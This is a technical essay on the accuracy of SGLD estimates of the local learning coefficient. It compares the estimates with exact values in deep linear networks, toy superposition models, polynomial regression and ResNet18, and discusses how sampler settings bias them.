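No theorem guarantees that SGLD works even here, because the gradient of a DLN's loss grows faster than the standard convergence theorems allow. Each entry of the product W_N ⋯ W₁ is a sum of products of N weights, one from each layer. The loss squares these entries, so it has degree 2N and its gradient has degree 2N − 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that a DLN meets the theorems' conditions only when N = 1, which is ordinary linear regression with no degeneracy.

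The loss w⁴ shows why fast growth is a problem. Without the noise and the pull, one SGLD step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². Once w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The gradient is steeper there, so the next step overshoots by more. A smaller ε raises this threshold, but Gaussian noise always has some chance of carrying the chain past it. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, which shows that the full-gradient version of the method diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

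The same calculation suggests why most chains don't diverge in practice. With ε = 2×10⁻⁸ and nβ = 72,000, as in the largest networks of the original test, a chain on w⁴ starts to diverge about 26 from the minimum. A typical sample lies about 0.035 from the minimum, so a chain of 50,000 steps will practically never get that far.

Real DLNs have a smaller margin for a safe step size, because their weights interact. For the loss w₁²w₂², the chain can drift along the line w₁ = 0 without changing the loss, but the valley around that line gets steeper as w₂ grows. If the chain drifts far enough, a step size that was safe at the start becomes too large. Only the pull towards w\* limits this drift, and at γ = 1 the pull is weak. This may account for some of the chains that diverged in both tests.

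A proof that these estimates are accurate would probably have to be local. The existing theorems concern whether a chain samples correctly over the whole weight space, but the estimator needs correct sampling only near w\*. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that similar theorems may be provable for a bounded region, but these would not cover their experiments, which do not confine the weights to one. They regard the question of which region a chain effectively explores as central to explaining its success. Until someone answers it, the accuracy of these estimates in DLNs has experimental support but no proof.

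## Whether the linear results carry over to nonlinear networks

Most people who estimate the LLC do so for transformers or image classifiers, where no exact value is available. Their confidence in the result rests largely on an argument from deep linear networks, which has three premises:

1. The estimator recovers known values in DLNs.
2. Nonlinear networks are degenerate in similar enough ways.
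3. Users can recognise good sampler settings without knowing the answer.

The DLN tests support the first premise with respect to the scale of λ, though the errors depend on the sampler and the kind of minimum. The other two premises need separate evidence.

### How similar the degeneracy is

Some of the structure carries over. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that ReLU units that are active on every input behave linearly, so the weight matrices around them act as a small DLN. Transformers contain a similar structure, because the query and key matrices of an attention head affect its attention scores only through their product.

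Deep linear networks (DLNs) lack a stronger kind of degeneracy that other models can have. The LLC of a DLN always equals half the codimension of the optimal weights, whereas in other models it can be lower. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that extrapolations from DLNs must account for this.

A network with one hidden unit and two weights, a and b, shows the difference. Suppose the correct output is zero for every input x. If the unit is linear, the network outputs abx and its loss is proportional to a²b². If the unit squares its input, the network outputs a(bx)² and its loss is proportional to a²b⁴. In both cases the optimal weights form the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which have codimension 1. Half the codimension, 1/2, is the correct λ for the linear unit, but the squaring unit has λ = 1/4 because its loss rises only with the fourth power of b as the weights leave the line b = 0. In a DLN,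 the loss rises quadratically as the weights leave the optimal set, except where families of solutions meet.

A sampler tuned on DLNs could easily miss the flatter directions. With the settings for the largest networks in the original test, the injected noise could move a weight only about 0.03 from its starting point over a whole chain, whereas samples should spread to about 0.09 in a direction where the loss rises as w⁶. Such a direction would then add about 0.001 to the estimate instead of its true 0.167. This error hardly matters for one direction but might for thousands, and nobody knows how common such directions are in trained networks.

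The loss of a ReLU network can also have kinks, whereas the loss of a DLN is a polynomial and therefore smooth everywhere. Chen, Lau and colleagues found that the loss of their toy model of superposition, a small ReLU network, is not twice differentiable at some important solutions. For one of these, a square arrangement of four inputs, they derived a coefficient of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side from which the weights approach it.

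The data also differ, because in the DLN tests some setting of the weights reproduced the source of the data exactly. Lau and colleagues explain that this guarantees relatively finite variance, a condition their derivation of the estimator uses. The condition requires that the average difference in log-likelihood between optimal weights and other weights be at least some fixed fraction of the average squared difference. It also requires that all optimal weights make the same predictions. They say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data. Trained networks are also rarely at an exact minimum, and Chen and Murfet's account of why estimates can be stable away from one is still tentative.

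### Evidence from small nonlinear networks

These differences don't show that the estimator fails outside DLNs, and a few experiments test it there directly.

Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. MALA used the full gradient and corrected its numerical errors, while SGLD used minibatches of 32 examples. Both used the same step size. Their estimates agreed at every dataset size tested, from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster.

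The agreement is good evidence that minibatch noise and numerical error had little effect on the estimates for this network. The true LLC was unknown, so the agreement does not show that either estimate was close to it. Two chains that start at the same point and take steps of the same size can both move too slowly along flat directions, and then they would agree on a value that is too low. Aoyagi's exact values for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units could provide a more direct test.

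*lambda_hat*, a software project by Dan MacKinlay, proposes a stronger reference for networks of up to about 100,000 weights. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a full-gradient method that gives the weights momentum and can therefore move farther between samples. The project's description gives the aim but no results. Even perfect sampling would not remove the bias from γ and a finite nβ.

Exact local learning coefficients are known for some solutions of the toy model of superposition, so SGLD estimates can be compared with them. The model's best solutions place the inputs at the corners of regular polygons.

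| Arrangement | Exact λ | Estimate (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the unused input | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The estimates are between 6% and 17% too high, which is close for a nonlinear network. However, Chen, Lau and colleagues chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the loss of its starting point. Discarding these low-loss chains may have raised the averages. They also report that the estimates follow the order theory predicts, but this is a weak test because two of the three exact values are equal. For the square arrangements with six inputs, they had estimates but no exact values.

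Experiments from 2023, which inspired part of the work in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (Lakkapragada, 2025), measured how the estimate scales in larger networks trained on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. The estimate grew in proportion to p for networks that had learned the rule, and roughly with p² for networks that had memorised a random table, at least for small tables. Both patterns match what theory predicts for an idealised network. For networks that had learned the rule, the estimates were about twice the value predicted for a single circuit, meaning one self-contained mechanism for doing the addition, and hardly depended on how many circuits a network had learned.

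This agreement is encouraging, because a sampler that returned mostly noise would not produce two different growth rates where they were predicted. But the predictions are less certain than the exact values for DLNs because they describe a simplified network. The unexplained factor of two is also a large discrepancy if the absolute value matters.

In a discussion of the post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob defended the estimator by citing the tests on deep linear networks (DLNs) and the modular addition experiments he had worked on. A critic replied that DLN results were not compelling evidence for large nonlinear networks. The critic found other measurements promising but not yet robust, and could not tell whether this was due to the sampler's settings or something more fundamental.

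### Recognising good settings without the answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested samplers where the true LLC is unknown. They estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, varying only the weights of the head being measured. They compared plain SGLD with RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, and repeated the estimates at checkpoints throughout training.

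For the head whose results Hitchcock and Hoogland show, the preconditioned sampler gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. It returned NaN when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that it can return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of a problem.

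There is no exact value to compare against here, so the main evidence of inaccuracy is disagreement between step sizes. If two settings give clearly different answers for the same weights, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because every setting may share the same error. For example, in small DLNs at generic weights, the preconditioned sampler's estimates agreed across settings but were consistently too high.

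A stable estimate can still be badly wrong. In one experiment, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to 500 points between −1 and 1, with sampler settings tuned for numerical stability. Fitting a polynomial is linear regression on powers of x, so the true λ is half the number of coefficients, or about 500 at degree 1,000. The estimates were well below the expected values and seemed to grow with the logarithm of the degree.

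Lakkapragada suggests that the model really is degenerate, because different polynomials might agree everywhere between −1 and 1. This is impossible, since the difference between two distinct polynomials has only finitely many zeros. The sampler's settings are a more likely explanation. Raising the coefficient of x²⁰ and lowering that of x²² by the same amount hardly changes the polynomial on this interval, and the curvature in that direction is only about 0.0001. With 500 examples, the usual nβ is about 80. At γ = 1, a direction with this curvature contributes about 0.004 to the estimate instead of 0.5, even if the chain runs long enough to settle. High-degree polynomials have many such directions.

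This model has no degeneracy and a known answer, yet an error of this size was still mistaken for a finding about the model. Such an error would be even harder to notice in a nonlinear network, where low estimates are expected. Lakkapragada also tested two-layer linear networks with a narrow middle, using the same settings. The fitted curve had coefficients about 13% and 14% below the exact ones, so the settings suited that model much better. For a ReLU autoencoder, the estimates rose along an almost perfectly straight line as the data became more complex. No exact value exists for the autoencoder, and the trend is only weak evidence that its estimates are accurate, because the polynomial estimates also followed a tidy trend.

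Settings that work at one point can also fail at another in the same network. When Chen, Lau and colleagues tracked their toy model through training, they could not know in advance which solutions a run would visit, so they used a single step size of 0.001. Some chains fell into solutions with a lower loss and gave negative estimates. The step sizes they later tuned by hand for individual solutions were 20 to 2,000 times smaller.

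Lau and colleagues faced the same problem with ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They made one calibration run for each set of experiments, then applied its settings to every checkpoint of every training run in the set. They removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand, and they report that these were rare and did not change the curves. But this does not remove wrong estimates that look normal.

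### Relative comparisons

The usual reply is that the absolute value of the estimate doesn't matter. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their ResNet18 estimates "cannot be calibrated", but find them useful for comparing models that differ in one respect. They found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy.

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor would leave such comparisons intact. The modular addition results suggest that this sometimes happens, since the estimates had the right growth rates even though they were off by a factor of two. But the error depends on the local geometry, which changes during training while the sampler's settings stay fixed. If the true λ rises by 5% between two checkpoints and the sampler's error factor falls by 10%, the estimate will fall.

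ResNet18 shows how this could happen, because it uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the output essentially unchanged. The LLC stays the same too, since Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not affect it. However, doubling the weights divides the curvature in those directions by four. With the settings from the learning-rate experiments (50,000 training images, a step size of 2×10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps), the quadratic model gives:

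| Weights | Curvature h | Contribution to λ̂ | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The SGLD chain is too short to converge in either case, so the estimate falls by almost three quarters even though the network computes the same function.

Training tends to lengthen these weights because the gradient is perpendicular to them, so without a penalty on weight size, every plain gradient step makes them longer. Higher learning rates, noisier batches and more momentum would usually lengthen them more, and so could lower the estimates even if λ stayed the same. Lau and colleagues did observe lower estimates under these settings. But in a separate experiment they penalised large weights, which should shorten the weights and raise the estimates, and the estimates still fell. Weight length may therefore explain part of the effect, but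 it can't explain all of it.

Symmetries like this one can be used to test the estimator even when the exact coefficient is unknown. In small ReLU networks, Lau and colleagues scaled one layer up and the next one down by a matching factor, which leaves the output unchanged. Their estimates stayed constant while the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they adjusted each layer's step size by hand, using the known factor. Plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps. The result is therefore better evidence for preconditioned samplers than for ordinary SGLD. A user who does not know how training has rescaled the layers would have to learn the adjustment from the gradients.

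Even an accurate comparison doesn't show what a change in the LLC means. In 2026, an informal experiment on toy models of superposition tested whether the estimate tracks the formation of new internal structure. Only about a quarter of 20 training runs that differed only in random seed showed a clean transition from one structure to another. In those runs, the estimate was higher at the transition than at randomly chosen moments. But it drifted about three times as much in a setting where no such transition occurs.

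This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the true LLC may have changed that much. It is more relevant to the common practice of reading a rise in the estimate as a sign that the network has learned something new. Lau and colleagues caution that the LLC measures how complex a solution is for one model. They construct a model with a single weight w that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The exact λ is 1/2 for the simple function but only 1/16 for the lookup table. They call the example contrived and suspect that real neural networks behave more sensibly. They leave that question to future work.
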